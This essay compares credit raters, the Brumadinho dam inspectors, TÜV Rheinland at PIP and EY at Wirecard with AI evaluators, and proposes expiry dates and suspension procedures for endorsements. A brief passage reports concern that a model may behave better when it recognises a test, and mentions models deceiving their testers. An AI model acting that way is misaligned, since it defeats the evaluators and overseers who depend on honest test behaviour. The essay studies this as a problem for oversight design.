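Mortgage borrowers began to miss more payments in late 2006. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) reports that senior managers at the agencies knew by early 2007 at the latest that they needed to downgrade. Yet in the first two weeks of July the agencies gave investment-grade ratings to over 2,000 more mortgage bonds and CDOs, according to the Center for Public Integrity. On 10 July Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and S&P put another $7.35 billion on its watchlist. In the last three months of the year Moody's downgraded almost 1,500 CDO securities. In early October, while it was making these downgrades daily, someone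 emailed its CDO managers to ask whether they should worry that their market share had slipped to 94%.

Within two years, the agencies downgraded 90% of the CDOs that had received AAA ratings between 2005 and 2007, and 80% fell to junk. Historically, far fewer than 1% of AAA ratings had ended that way. The sudden downgrades set off forced sales and helped cause the wider crisis. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations argues that earlier and more frequent downgrades could have deflated the housing bubble gradually.

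An agency with too few staff may not learn that anything is wrong. *Why They Keep Missing*, a study of country ratings, separates the decision to reassess a country from the decision about its grade. Reassessments are expensive, so agencies don't do them continuously, and their timing depends on many factors besides the country's economic health.

### When a downgrade could cause the default

Unlike warnings in most fields, a downgrade can make the danger worse. Lenders may respond by charging more interest or demanding their money back, which may bankrupt a borrower that would otherwise have survived. Moody's has cited the "potentially self-fulfilling nature of ratings" as a reason to take particular care over downgrades.

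In a hypothetical case, a company has a 30% chance of failing if its rating stays the same and a 60% chance if the agency downgrades it. If the current rating implies a 30% risk and the lower one implies 60%, whichever the agency chooses will be accurate. Keeping the higher rating protects the company's employees and existing lenders, but anyone who buys its bonds in the meantime takes on a 30% risk of a failure that the downgrade would have warned them about.

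The energy company Enron may have put the agencies in this position in 2001. Senator Joseph Lieberman gave the dates at the US Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Rating the Raters* hearing in March 2002. On 8 November, Enron disclosed that it had overstated its earnings by more than half a billion dollars since 1997, and its shares fell to $8.41. Moody's and S&P kept it at investment grade until 28 November, when the shares were trading at just over a dollar. Enron filed for bankruptcy four days later.

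The agencies blamed Enron for misleading them. Standard & Poor's gave the committee copies of presentations that it said were materially false, and the Los Angeles Times' *Rating Firms Say Enron Misled Them* reported that Enron had never disclosed some of its partnerships. This is a good explanation for the high rating in October, but a weaker one for the 20 days after 8 November, when the agencies knew that Enron's published earnings had been wrong for years.

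The agencies also knew that a downgrade might put Enron out of business. Enron would have to repay some of its debts early if it lost its investment-grade rating, and its rival Dynegy was preparing to rescue it with a takeover. A downgrade in early November could have stopped the takeover, on which the rating depended. Dynegy pulled out on the day the agencies eventually downgraded Enron. Powerful people also had a stake in the rating. The *Los Angeles Times* described calls to Moody's from Robert Rubin, an executive at Citigroup, one of Enron's lenders, and from the chairman of the New York Stock Exchange. Moody's testified that the calls had no effect, and Citigroup said Rubin was never put through.

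When an agency downgrades late, it is hard to tell whether it feared causing a collapse or misjudged the risk. Moody's put the investment bank Lehman Brothers on watch only five days before the bank went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, and cut its rating by ten grades on the day of the bankruptcy. Banks depend heavily on their lenders' confidence, so an earlier downgrade could have been dangerous, but Moody's may also have expected Lehman to survive.

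Waiting makes this problem worse. A healthy company can usually survive a one-grade downgrade, but one that has already lost its lenders' trust may not. An agency therefore has the best chance of not causing a default if it downgrades early, before it is sure.

### The penalty for going first

An agency may hesitate to downgrade a country before its rivals do. *First-mover disadvantage* (Klusak, Kraemer and Vu, 2022) compares the first agency to downgrade a country with the first mouse to reach a trap, which dies while the others share the cheese. Most countries pay for their ratings and can cancel the contract, as Turkey did with S&P in January 2013 after a series of downgrades.

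Klusak and colleagues studied 102 countries that all three big agencies rated between January 2000 and January 2019. They found 55 episodes in which all three downgraded a country within five years, after a period of stable or rising ratings. S&P moved first in 62% of them. Moody's typically downgraded 313 days after the first agency did. Each downgrade by S&P raised by 2.4 percentage points the chance that the country would have ended its contract three years later. The increase was 3.3 points for countries with smaller debts, and the study found no significant effect for large borrowers.

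These results show a penalty for downgrading more clearly than a penalty for going first. Klusak and colleagues found no statistically significant additional effect of being the first to downgrade. They also couldn't get comparable data on contracts that Moody's and Fitch had lost. Of the 22 contracts S&P lost, 14 were lost in one batch in February 2011, including those with Germany and Switzerland, which had S&P's top rating and so had little reason to punish it. Klusak and colleagues allow for differences between years, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this problem.

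S&P also kept downgrading first, and its lead in downgrades was larger between 2015 and 2018 than in any earlier period of the study. Either the lost contracts didn't matter enough to change its behaviour, or it valued a reputation for speed more than the contracts. Individual analysts may feel the pressure more strongly than the company does. In 2012 Italian prosecutors charged analysts from S&P and Fitch with market manipulation after the agencies repeatedly downgraded Italy, and the court took five years to acquit them.

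An agency can reduce its risk of blame by moving with the others. If all three agencies are wrong about a bond, investors may blame bad luck, but if only one is wrong, they will blame that one. *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies* (Lugo, Croce and Faff, 2014) looked for this behaviour by measuring how much one agency's downgrade hastened another's. It covered 9,242 slices of US mortgage securities that the agencies downgraded, or put on watch, between June 2007 and July 2011.

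Fitch downgraded first on average. But Moody's and S&P each responded more to the other than to Fitch, and they influenced Fitch more than it influenced them. Lugo and colleagues attribute this to reputation, since Fitch has a much smaller market share and its downgrades move prices less. Agencies might also reasonably follow one another because a rival's downgrade contains information. If so, Moody's and S&P apparently thought Fitch's downgrades contained less. An early warning may therefore do little good if it comes from the least respected of several validators.

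### Evidence that reputation wins

Some researchers have found that agencies mostly resist these pressures. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2004) examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P and the prices of the borrowers' bonds. Delaying a downgrade gives bond traders time to notice the trouble first, so if agencies were protecting valuable clients, traders should anticipate those clients' downgrades more than other downgrades. Covitz and Harrison found that conflicts of interest had no important influence, and concluded that agencies act mainly to protect their reputations.

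Sam Bonsall, Karl Muller and colleagues reached a similar view in 2022. According to Weidner, they studied the ratings of 537 companies from 2003 to 2015, focusing on the part of each rating based on the agency's judgement rather than on verifiable financial results. The ratings of riskier companies were more accurate and more timely, and agencies were much less likely to have misrated companies that later went bankrupt. The researchers think agencies take more care, and assign their best analysts, where a mistake would be most conspicuous. Bonsall acknowledges that the findings don't completely rule out misrating when issuers pay for their ratings.

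DeHaan found that while the agencies' mortgage ratings were failing, their ratings of ordinary companies became no less accurate, and by most measures improved after the crisis. Borrowers paid for both kinds of rating, so the payment arrangement alone can't explain the mortgage failures.

These findings can be reconciled with those of Herpfer and Maturana. Suppose agencies make 80% of warranted downgrades on time for risky companies and 50% for safe ones, and each figure is 10 percentage points lower when the downgrade would be costly for the client. Someone comparing risky companies with safe ones would find that reputation makes agencies careful, while someone comparing costly downgrades with less costly ones would find that agencies favour their clients. Both would be right, since an agency can care a great deal about its reputation and still favour its clients slightly. Kisgen, Osborn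 and Reuter conclude that Moody's balances accuracy against pleasing its corporate clients.

The balance also depends on how much business one client brings. A typical company is one of thousands that pay for a rating, so an agency loses little if it leaves. In the mortgage market, the same investment banks brought one deal after another. Herpfer and Maturana cite research showing that agencies gave more generous ratings to mortgage securities from clients who brought them more business. Richard Michalek, a former analyst at Moody's, told senators that his boss had asked the banks which analysts were difficult, and then asked Michalek why he shouldn't be fired.

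Covitz and Harrison wrote before the height of the mortgage boom and studied bonds, where an agency depends less on any one client. Their result is good evidence that reputation can outweigh fees, but it doesn't show that reputation will outweigh them when a few clients provide much of an agency's income.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so in this respect evaluating them is closer to rating mortgage securities than to rating ordinary corporate debt. An evaluator that loses one of these companies loses much of what it evaluates, even if it charges no fees. So the finding that rating agencies discipline themselves when they have thousands of clients is only mildly reassuring.

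The agencies' failure to retest old securities is the part of their record most relevant to AI evaluators. Evaluators regularly devise better tests, and each new test could reveal that an earlier verdict was too favourable. They have little reason to run new tests on last year's model, since developers and readers are more interested in the next one. But people may still be using the old model and citing the verdict. An evaluator could limit the problem by running each important new test on every model it has endorsed that is still in use.

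An AI evaluator could also show the same reluctance to reverse itself as the agencies do, without adopting it as a policy. Its verdicts are usually broad, such as "low" or "very low" risk, so the risk can rise a lot before the wording has to change. An agency with 17 grades can at least signal a small deterioration with a small downgrade.

Rating agencies' fear of causing a default mostly doesn't apply to AI evaluators. Withdrawing an endorsement doesn't make a model more likely to deceive its users. The main exception is a security hole that the developer hasn't fixed yet, and briefly delaying the announcement usually deals with that. But if customers or governments made contracts depend automatically on an evaluator's approval, as Enron's lenders did with its rating, withdrawing that approval could quickly ruin a developer. The evaluator would then have the same reason to hesitate as the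 agencies had in November 2001.

Reputation is also harder to rely on in AI, because outsiders have far fewer outcomes against which to check an evaluator's judgments. Rating agencies judge thousands of borrowers on one scale. If an agency gives 1,000 borrowers a rating that implies a 0.94% annual default risk and the true risk is 2.41%, about 24 will default in a year instead of 9, and researchers will notice. An evaluator that made the same mistake about ten AI models would see one failure roughly every four years, on average, instead of every eleven. It could be badly wrong for a decade before anyone could prove it from the results.

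Even credit raters are judged late, and the wrong ones can be blamed. DeHaan found that lenders relied less on corporate ratings after the crisis, although those ratings hadn't got worse, and began to use them again a few years later. In the meantime, investors in a company can watch the price of its bonds or shares. Enron's share price had been falling for weeks while the company was still rated investment grade. A developer's share price depends mostly on what it is likely to earn, so the public would learn little from it about a hidden flaw in a model that was selling well.

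## Why inspectors and auditors keep certifying what they doubt

Investors can compare a credit rating with the company's share price, but people who work below a dam usually have only the inspector's word that it will hold. Inspectors and auditors also face two pressures that are less evident in credit ratings. Clients can replace them if they refuse to sign, and withdrawing a certificate may give claimants evidence that issuing it was negligent.

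### Dismissal and lawsuits

A large borrower often wants ratings from two or three agencies, so it gains little by dropping the strictest, but a mine owner may need only one inspector's signature. Suppose an unsafe dam has a 30% chance of passing each time a competent inspector examines it, because the evidence is ambiguous. If the owner can replace an inspector who refuses, and can try up to three, the chance of getting a certificate rises to 66%. All the inspectors may be honest, but the public sees only the certificate, not the refusals. An inspector who has heard about an earlier dismissal also knows that refusing could get them dismissed.

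Fear of liability matters most after an inspector has certified something. Suppose an inspection company finds a fault in a product it has certified. If it withdraws the certificate, it faces a 40% chance of a lawsuit costing €10 million, an expected cost of €4 million. If it stays silent, it faces a 5% chance of an accident costing it €50 million, an expected cost of €2.5 million. A company that considered only money would stay silent unless the chance of an accident exceeded 8%.

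But courts tend to treat someone who knew of a danger more harshly than someone who missed it, and insurers may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. If proof of knowledge doubled the cost of an accident to €100 million, the expected cost of silence would be €5 million, and the company would be better off speaking up. Fear of lawsuits therefore encourages silence mainly when the company thinks nobody could prove what it knew.

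The law can reduce this fear. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops claimants from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence. But the rule may not protect a letter that explains what was wrong with the original inspection, and people who relied on the certificate need that explanation most.

### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho and killed 270 people, many of them workers at the mine. The dam held tailings, the waste from processing iron ore, which can liquefy, meaning that solid material suddenly starts to flow like a liquid. A Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable four months before the collapse.

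Engineers measure a dam's stability by its safety factor, the strength holding the dam in place divided by the forces pushing it towards failure. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers expected to need a factor of at least 1.3 for liquefaction but calculated 1.09, so the dam had only 9% more strength than it needed to stand, rather than at least 30%.

Even the 9% was doubtful. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) points out that the calculation relied on unreliable water pressure readings. None of the instruments for measuring movement inside the dam had been installed correctly, and the audit had no information about what could trigger liquefaction. If these problems made the dam look just 10% stronger than it was, the true safety factor would have been 0.99.

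The engineers discussed their doubts in emails that investigators later seized. The BBC's *Brazil dam* quotes one from 13 May 2018, in which Makoto Namba wrote that "everything points that it won't pass." In the version that Brazilian newspapers published, Namba also predicted that Vale would, as always, push them against the wall and ask whether they would sign anyway. Another email two days later included a warning that the results left TÜV SÜD in "a very vulnerable position".

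Namba had reason to expect pressure. According to a prosecutors' document described by Insurance Journal (2019), Vale had dropped another inspection firm, Tractebel, after it refused to certify the dam. Vale's stated reason was "divergences in the criteria" for judging safety. The BBC reports that two firms in total had refused and lost their work. TÜV SÜD had contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site. Prosecutors allege that Vale executives told Namba to sign or risk losing the contract, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale German auditing firm*.

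The engineers were able to sign the certificate by attaching conditions to it. One was that there be no explosions around the site, a condition unlikely to be met in a mining area. A condition can be a useful warning if it is likely to hold and readers can tell when it stops holding. This one was doubtful from the first day, and the workers in the canteen could hardly have known that their safety depended on it.

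TÜV SÜD says its declaration described the dam's condition when it sent the document to Vale, and that a very comprehensive report came with it. That is a fair answer to Vale, which could read the report and had its own engineers, but a weak one to the people living and working downstream. The certificate affected them because it helped to keep the mine open.

In September 2018, TÜV SÜD certified the dam despite doubts. Its silence after vouching began when staff kept discussing the danger but left the certificate in force. On 9 November, eleven weeks before the collapse, one of them wrote, "This dam has a liquefaction problem." Withdrawing the certificate then would have meant explaining why TÜV SÜD had issued it in the first place.

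Two days after the collapse, employees acknowledged to managers that they had certified three other dams. One told his boss not to worry, because the collapse had affected all three. The BBC takes this to mean that nobody could now check the work. On 12 March TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams, and that its calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". People near those dams needed to know this, but a claimant's lawyer would also want to quote it. TÜV SÜD sent the letter only after the collapse had made silence about the other dams far more dangerous.

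### Where the Brumadinho cases stand

Almost eight years later, no court has decided whether TÜV SÜD's German parent company is liable. More than 1,500 claimants are seeking over €600 million from it in Munich. They argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to certify the dam, people would have evacuated the area and miners would not have gone to work. TÜV SÜD denies liability and says its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), by Pogust Goodhead, which represents the claimants, reports that the court is applying Brazilian law and that close relatives of the dead are each asking for around €680,000.

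The court scheduled hearings for 2, 3 and 10 December 2026 to question two Brazilian engineers and a German one. Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter* explains that the court mainly wants to find out what data the German engineer had and whether he could have judged the dam's stability from them. The claimants' lawyer says that worried Brazilian staff gave this engineer a presentation and that the decision to certify followed immediately. Knauth (2026), in *Unfall*, reports that the first Brazilian witness told the court that staff had seen the German engineer as a kind of superior. A technical expert still has to submit an opinion.

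According to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, prosecutors in Munich have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide but had not charged him by 1 December. ECCHR, a human-rights organisation that supported the original complaint, warns that the time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029. In May the prosecutors said they expected to finish by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

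Brazil has moved faster. In January 2020 prosecutors charged sixteen people over the deaths, including five who worked for TÜV SÜD. They alleged that both companies knew how critical the dam's condition was and hid it from the authorities and the public, Agência Brasil (2020) reported. The trial began in February 2026, according to the ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). In April Brazil's Superior Court of Justice revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of evidence, Agência Brasil (2026) reported. In June the court was considering requests that could invalidate the criminal proceedings, Costa reported in *Brumadinho* (2026), but the engineer who testified in Munich on 2 December said the case against him was still running.

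Brazil's comptroller general (CGU) found two TÜV SÜD companies administratively liable for certifying an unsafe dam. When the companies asked for reconsideration, the CGU's technical note *Nota Tecnica 2449 2024 pedido reconsideracao TUV SUD* (2024) supported the finding. Vale agreed in 2023 to pay $55.9 million to settle US charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). Vale neither admitted nor denied those charges, and the SEC agreed not to oppose dismissal of the claims that Vale had acted fraudulently or recklessly.

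Insurance Journal (2021) reported that TÜV SÜD had stopped offering dam inspections by January 2021. The legal costs of the certificate may still be enormous, but an engineer who fears losing a contract next month may give little weight to a court judgment that could be ten years away.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland didn't test

Another German inspection company, TÜV Rheinland, approved a dangerous product, apparently without knowing about the danger. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It filled most of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approval documents.

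European law required PIP to have an independent body check its design file and quality control system. TÜV Rheinland certified both from 1997, which allowed PIP to put the European CE safety mark on its implants. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants themselves. Its staff visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and always announced the visits in advance, so PIP's employees had time to hide the industrial silicone and the records of it.

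Surprise visits might have made a large difference, because even a thorough inspector can learn very little if the company chooses what the inspector finds. If, for example, each surprise visit had a 30% chance of exposing the silicone and each announced visit had a 2% chance, eight surprise visits would have had a 94% chance of uncovering the fraud, compared with 15% for eight announced visits.

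Surgeons eventually noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often and alerted the French medicines regulator. Its inspectors went to the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved silicone. A court later convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to fulfil their duties. The court left the question of whether patients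 could claim damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason to suspect the implants.

French courts disagreed. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent. The Paris ruling is compatible with the European one, since a certifier with no general duty to search can still be careless about the signs it comes across.

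The European rule makes some sense, because certifiers would charge much more if they had to treat every manufacturer as a suspected fraudster. But a certifier whose duty to investigate begins when it finds something suspicious has a reason to ask fewer questions. The EU has since reduced this problem by requiring certifiers of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

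TÜV Rheinland's failure was therefore different from TÜV SÜD's. TÜV SÜD's engineers had already written the problem down, so a stiffer penalty for hiding known problems might have changed what they did in November 2018. The same penalty would not have helped PIP's patients unless it had also made TÜV Rheinland look harder. It might have made things worse, because a certifier that fears punishment for hiding what it finds can protect itself by investigating less.

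### Who reveals corporate fraud

Auditors of company accounts have a better chance of discovering fraud than TÜV Rheinland had, because their job is to examine business records. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors accounted for about 10% of cases and the US financial regulator for 7%, compared with 17% for employees and 13% each for journalists and the regulators of particular industries.

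Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by who has information and who gains from using it. Employees come across fraud in the course of their work, whereas most outsiders have to go looking for it. Auditors also have good access, but they may lose the client if they expose a fraud, and there is little evidence that doing so wins them new ones. Reputation was a weak incentive for almost everyone except journalists working on large cases.

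Money seemed to matter more. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim part of the money recovered, so rewards are especially likely in health care. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. They did so despite the risk to their careers. Of the employees named as whistle-blowers, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities cut.

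The 10% figure is a little unfair to auditors. If an auditor finds false figures in a draft and makes the company correct them before publication, the public never hears of a fraud, so the study has nothing to count. The figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining frauds the auditors had suspected. Some auditors may have kept quiet, while others may have believed forged documents.

### Wirecard's missing money

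The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for every year from 2009 to 2018. In 2020 it emerged that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's reported assets, probably did not exist.

The *Financial Times* journalist Dan McCrum began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and investors betting on a fall in its share price published accusations in 2016. In January 2019 the newspaper, with help from a lawyer who had worked in Wirecard's Singapore office, reported suspected forgery there. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning new bets against the shares and filing a criminal complaint against the journalists. EY approved Wirecard's 2018 accounts that April.

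One of EY's own employees also warned the firm in 2016 that senior Wirecard managers might have committed fraud and that one of them had tried to bribe an auditor in India, according to a 2020 report in the *Financial Times*. EY had its fraud specialists investigate but continued to approve the accounts.

Simply asking a bank in Singapore to confirm Wirecard's balances might have uncovered the missing money. Wirecard claimed to hold up to €1 billion in accounts there, supposedly looked after by a trustee. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. Auditors normally get confirmation directly from a bank because a dishonest client can forge any document it handles.

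Further newspaper reports in October 2019 led Wirecard to hire another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special investigation. In April 2020 KPMG said it could not verify that most of the profits from Wirecard's outside partners were real. EY then pressed for proof of the money, which had supposedly moved to the Philippines. Two banks there replied that the documents showing the deposits were fake. On 18 June EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

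EY's refusal to sign shows that an auditor's signature still mattered after a decade of misplaced trust. It also gave investors an obvious reason to sue EY over the accounts it had approved earlier. But by then the decision rule strongly favoured speaking. KPMG had been unable to find the evidence and journalists were watching closely, so EY could expect someone else to discover the truth if it signed again.

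EY called the affair an elaborate fraud involving people in several countries, designed to deceive investors and auditors. That is true, and Wirecard also fooled banks and regulators, but the deception doesn't explain why EY had accepted weaker evidence from a company that had attracted so many accusations. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in its Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

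### Knowing, avoiding and believing

The three cases differ in how much the validator knew, though the evidence leaves room for doubt about each.

| Validator | What it had in front of it | What it left undone | Did it know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD at Brumadinho | Its own low safety factor and its engineers' written doubts | Refusing or withdrawing the certificate | Some of its engineers did, but the Munich court is still examining what the German engineer knew |
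| TÜV Rheinland at PIP | Documents and a factory prepared for each visit | Surprise visits and tests of the implants | PIP deceived it, and it had looked too little |
| EY at Wirecard | Public accusations and a warning from its own staff | Direct confirmation from the bank in Singapore | Wirecard deceived it about the money, but it had passed up chances to find out |

None of this proves that EY or TÜV Rheinland avoided the truth on purpose. Proving that would require evidence that someone considered a check and rejected it for fear of what it might reveal. An inspector or auditor might also skip a check because of a tight budget, habit or trust in a long-standing client, and the public would be just as badly protected.

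AI evaluators currently look more exposed to TÜV Rheinland's problem than to TÜV SÜD's. There is no public record of an AI evaluator privately writing that a model was unsafe while leaving its approval in place. But a developer usually knows when an evaluator is coming, and the model may know too. METR objected in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test, which is similar to the problem with PIP's announced visits. A PIP employee had to carry the silicone out of sight, whereas a model that recognises a test can simply change its own behaviour.

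Evaluators can easily repeat EY's mistake because they may rely mostly on the developer's own evidence, as METR did for its summary on Mythos 5.1. An evaluator can believe a developer is honest and still ask for the original test logs, just as an auditor should ask the bank for its records.

AI evaluators would, for now, face less pressure than TÜV SÜD's engineers did. A mine like Vale's needed a certificate, so a refusal could have stopped work there, while most AI developers can release a model without any evaluator's approval. An evaluator's refusal therefore threatens the developer's income less, and the developer is less likely to ask, as Vale did, whether the evaluator will sign anyway. But the refusal also protects fewer people. If governments made approval compulsory, a refusal could stop a release, and developers would have more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

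Compulsory approval might also lead more people to sue evaluators, since an approval with legal force would be easier to blame for an accident. An evaluator that reviewed a model in January and developed a better test in June would then have to consider whether running the new test might create evidence against the January review.

### The certificates nobody hears about

Inspectors and auditors can reply that Brumadinho, PIP and Wirecard are famous because they are unusual. Inspection companies check huge numbers of lifts, cars and boilers, most of which work safely, and most audited accounts contain no serious fraud. Three scandals can't establish how often inspectors sign certificates they doubt, though they can show how it happens.

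This is a good reply to anyone who thinks most certificates are worthless, but it is less reassuring about inspectors who keep quiet about their doubts. Suppose 10,000 dams need inspection and 9,950 are sound. An inspector who approves all 10,000 without looking will be right 99.5% of the time, but will warn nobody about the 50 that might collapse. It is fairer to judge inspectors by how they handle those 50, and the inspectors who refused to certify Vale's dam show that some do pass this test. However, they lost the work, and the dam was certified anyway.

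The problem can also look smaller than it is, because people study only the failures that are discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud stays hidden. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, who had no earlier opinions to defend and strong reason to look closely. By comparing these companies with others, the paper estimates that only about a third of frauds normally come to light, and that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

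On these figures, 100 of every 1,000 companies would be committing fraud and about 67 of those frauds would stay hidden, so about 7% of the 967 companies with no scandal would still be fraudulent. The estimate assumes that nearly all the frauds at Andersen's former clients came out, and if some stayed hidden, the true figure is higher. It supports the auditors' claim that most companies are honest, but it doesn't show how many of the hidden frauds their auditors had noticed. To learn that, researchers would have to recheck a random sample of audits and compare the results with what the auditors had reported, as researchers did in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

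## How to make an endorsement easy to withdraw

TÜV SÜD could hardly have withdrawn its certificate for the dam at Brumadinho without explaining why it had issued it. A validator can make such an explanation less painful by stating, before it signs, when the endorsement will end and what would end it sooner. In the decision rule, this lowers R, the embarrassment of reversing an earlier judgement. It has much less effect on A, the access or income that a developer might take away, because A depends mainly on who chooses and pays the validator.

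### What the endorsement should say

A narrow scope limits how much the validator has to take back. ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2012), the international standard for organisations that certify products, defines the scope of a certificate as the product, the certification scheme and the dated standards that the product meets. An AI evaluator could similarly name the model version, the safeguards it tested and the risk it examined. If a later test showed that the model could help with cyberattacks, the evaluator could withdraw its earlier finding about cyberattacks and leave its finding about biological weapons in place.

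An expiry date on an endorsement lets a validator who has doubts decline to renew it instead of announcing a reversal. It also limits the harm from silence. If a validator discovers a flaw at a random point in the endorsement's term and tells nobody, readers will rely on a one-year endorsement for another six months on average, but on a three-month endorsement for only six weeks.

Shorter terms cost more, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that even a limited audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Four such audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, so evaluators would probably have to limit most renewals to checking what had changed.

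Validity conditions cover changes that happen before the expiry date. A good condition is likely to hold at first, unlike TÜV SÜD's condition about explosions near the dam, and outsiders should be able to tell when it fails. METR's proposed condition about other major developers using Claude at scale meets the second requirement, because news of such a large deal would probably get out.

The validator can also name triggers, which are events that oblige it to review its endorsement by a set date, without presuming the result. Triggers could include a serious incident or the arrival of a better test. A better-test trigger would have forced the rating agencies to recheck their old mortgage ratings in 2006. A validator that reopens a review because of a trigger is keeping a promise, so it doesn't have to begin by admitting a mistake. This helps protect later reports, which are the ones at risk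 in Li's model.

### Findings that lapse when their assumptions fail

Brundage and colleagues want to make part of this automatic. Each audit finding would list the assumptions behind it, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people can use the model. It would also define which changes are large enough to matter. After such a change, the finding would not be fully valid until an auditor had reviewed it. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, respond to new releases and incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change from day to day.

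An automatic lapse lowers R because nobody at the evaluator has to persuade colleagues that their verdict was wrong. The developer also has less opportunity to talk the evaluator out of withdrawing the endorsement. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on which changes should trigger a lapse. If every small update did, a model updated weekly would rarely have an endorsement. Counting only large updates would allow many small ones to transform the model without review. An evaluator could reduce this problem by running the same short set of tests after each update and suspending its endorsement when the total change since the original review passed a limit.

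Six of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, and several others work for organisations that test, rate or insure AI systems. Many of them would benefit if developers needed regular audits, but they also know the work well, and the proposal would make evaluators give up their own findings more often, so it isn't simply self-serving. According to the paper, its contributors don't necessarily agree with all of it.

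Automatic lapses work best when something changes, and may do nothing about a mistake that was there from the start. If an evaluator discovers in June that a model could already deceive its testers in January, the version and safeguards may still match the January finding, so the endorsement might not lapse. Certifiers and auditors have procedures for this situation.

### How certifiers suspend a certificate

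A certifier prepares for a withdrawal in its first contract with the client. Under the ISO/IEC 17065 requirements, reproduced in a US Department of Agriculture checklist (USDA, 2019), the client must agree to keep its claims within the certificate's scope, promptly report changes that may affect its compliance, and stop advertising the certificate if the certifier suspends or withdraws it.

When the certifier confirms that a product no longer meets the requirements, it has four main options:

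1. It can let the certificate continue under conditions, such as more frequent checks.
2. It can reduce the scope to exclude the faulty versions of the product.
3. It can suspend the certificate while the client fixes the problem.
4. It can withdraw the certificate.

If the certifier chooses suspension, it must tell the client how to get the certificate back and correct its public information so that nobody thinks the product is still certified. DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, which covers certificates for companies' management systems, describes suspension as the normal first step, followed by withdrawal if the client doesn't resolve the problem in time. UKAS, the British body that accredits certifiers, usually expects a suspension to last no more than three months, or nine in exceptional cases, according to its *Sanctions*.

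These intermediate steps make it easier to act on incomplete evidence. An evaluator that thinks there is a 40% chance that its favourable finding is wrong may be unwilling to withdraw it, but can reasonably suspend it for a month while it checks. The standard also requires someone who took no part in the evaluation to decide whether to certify, and the same rule applies when a suspension or withdrawal calls for a new decision. This should reduce the influence of evaluators' pride in their own work, though less so if the person deciding agreed with the original verdict.

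The procedure is weaker at informing the public. Under the standard, the certifier must keep most of what it learns confidential and warn the client before publishing anything, so readers can find out that a certificate is no longer valid without learning why. That may be enough for a toaster, which they can replace, but people who depend on an AI model would want to know whether the problem was a late document or a model that deceives its users.

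### What auditors do when they learn a report was wrong

US company auditors have a procedure that deals almost exactly with silence after vouching. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for firms that audit listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 2905* applies when an auditor learns of facts that already existed when it signed its report. The steps are:

1. The auditor finds out as soon as practicable whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed at the time. It discusses the matter with the client and asks for help.
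2. It considers whether the facts would have changed its report, and whether people who would care about them are still relying on it.
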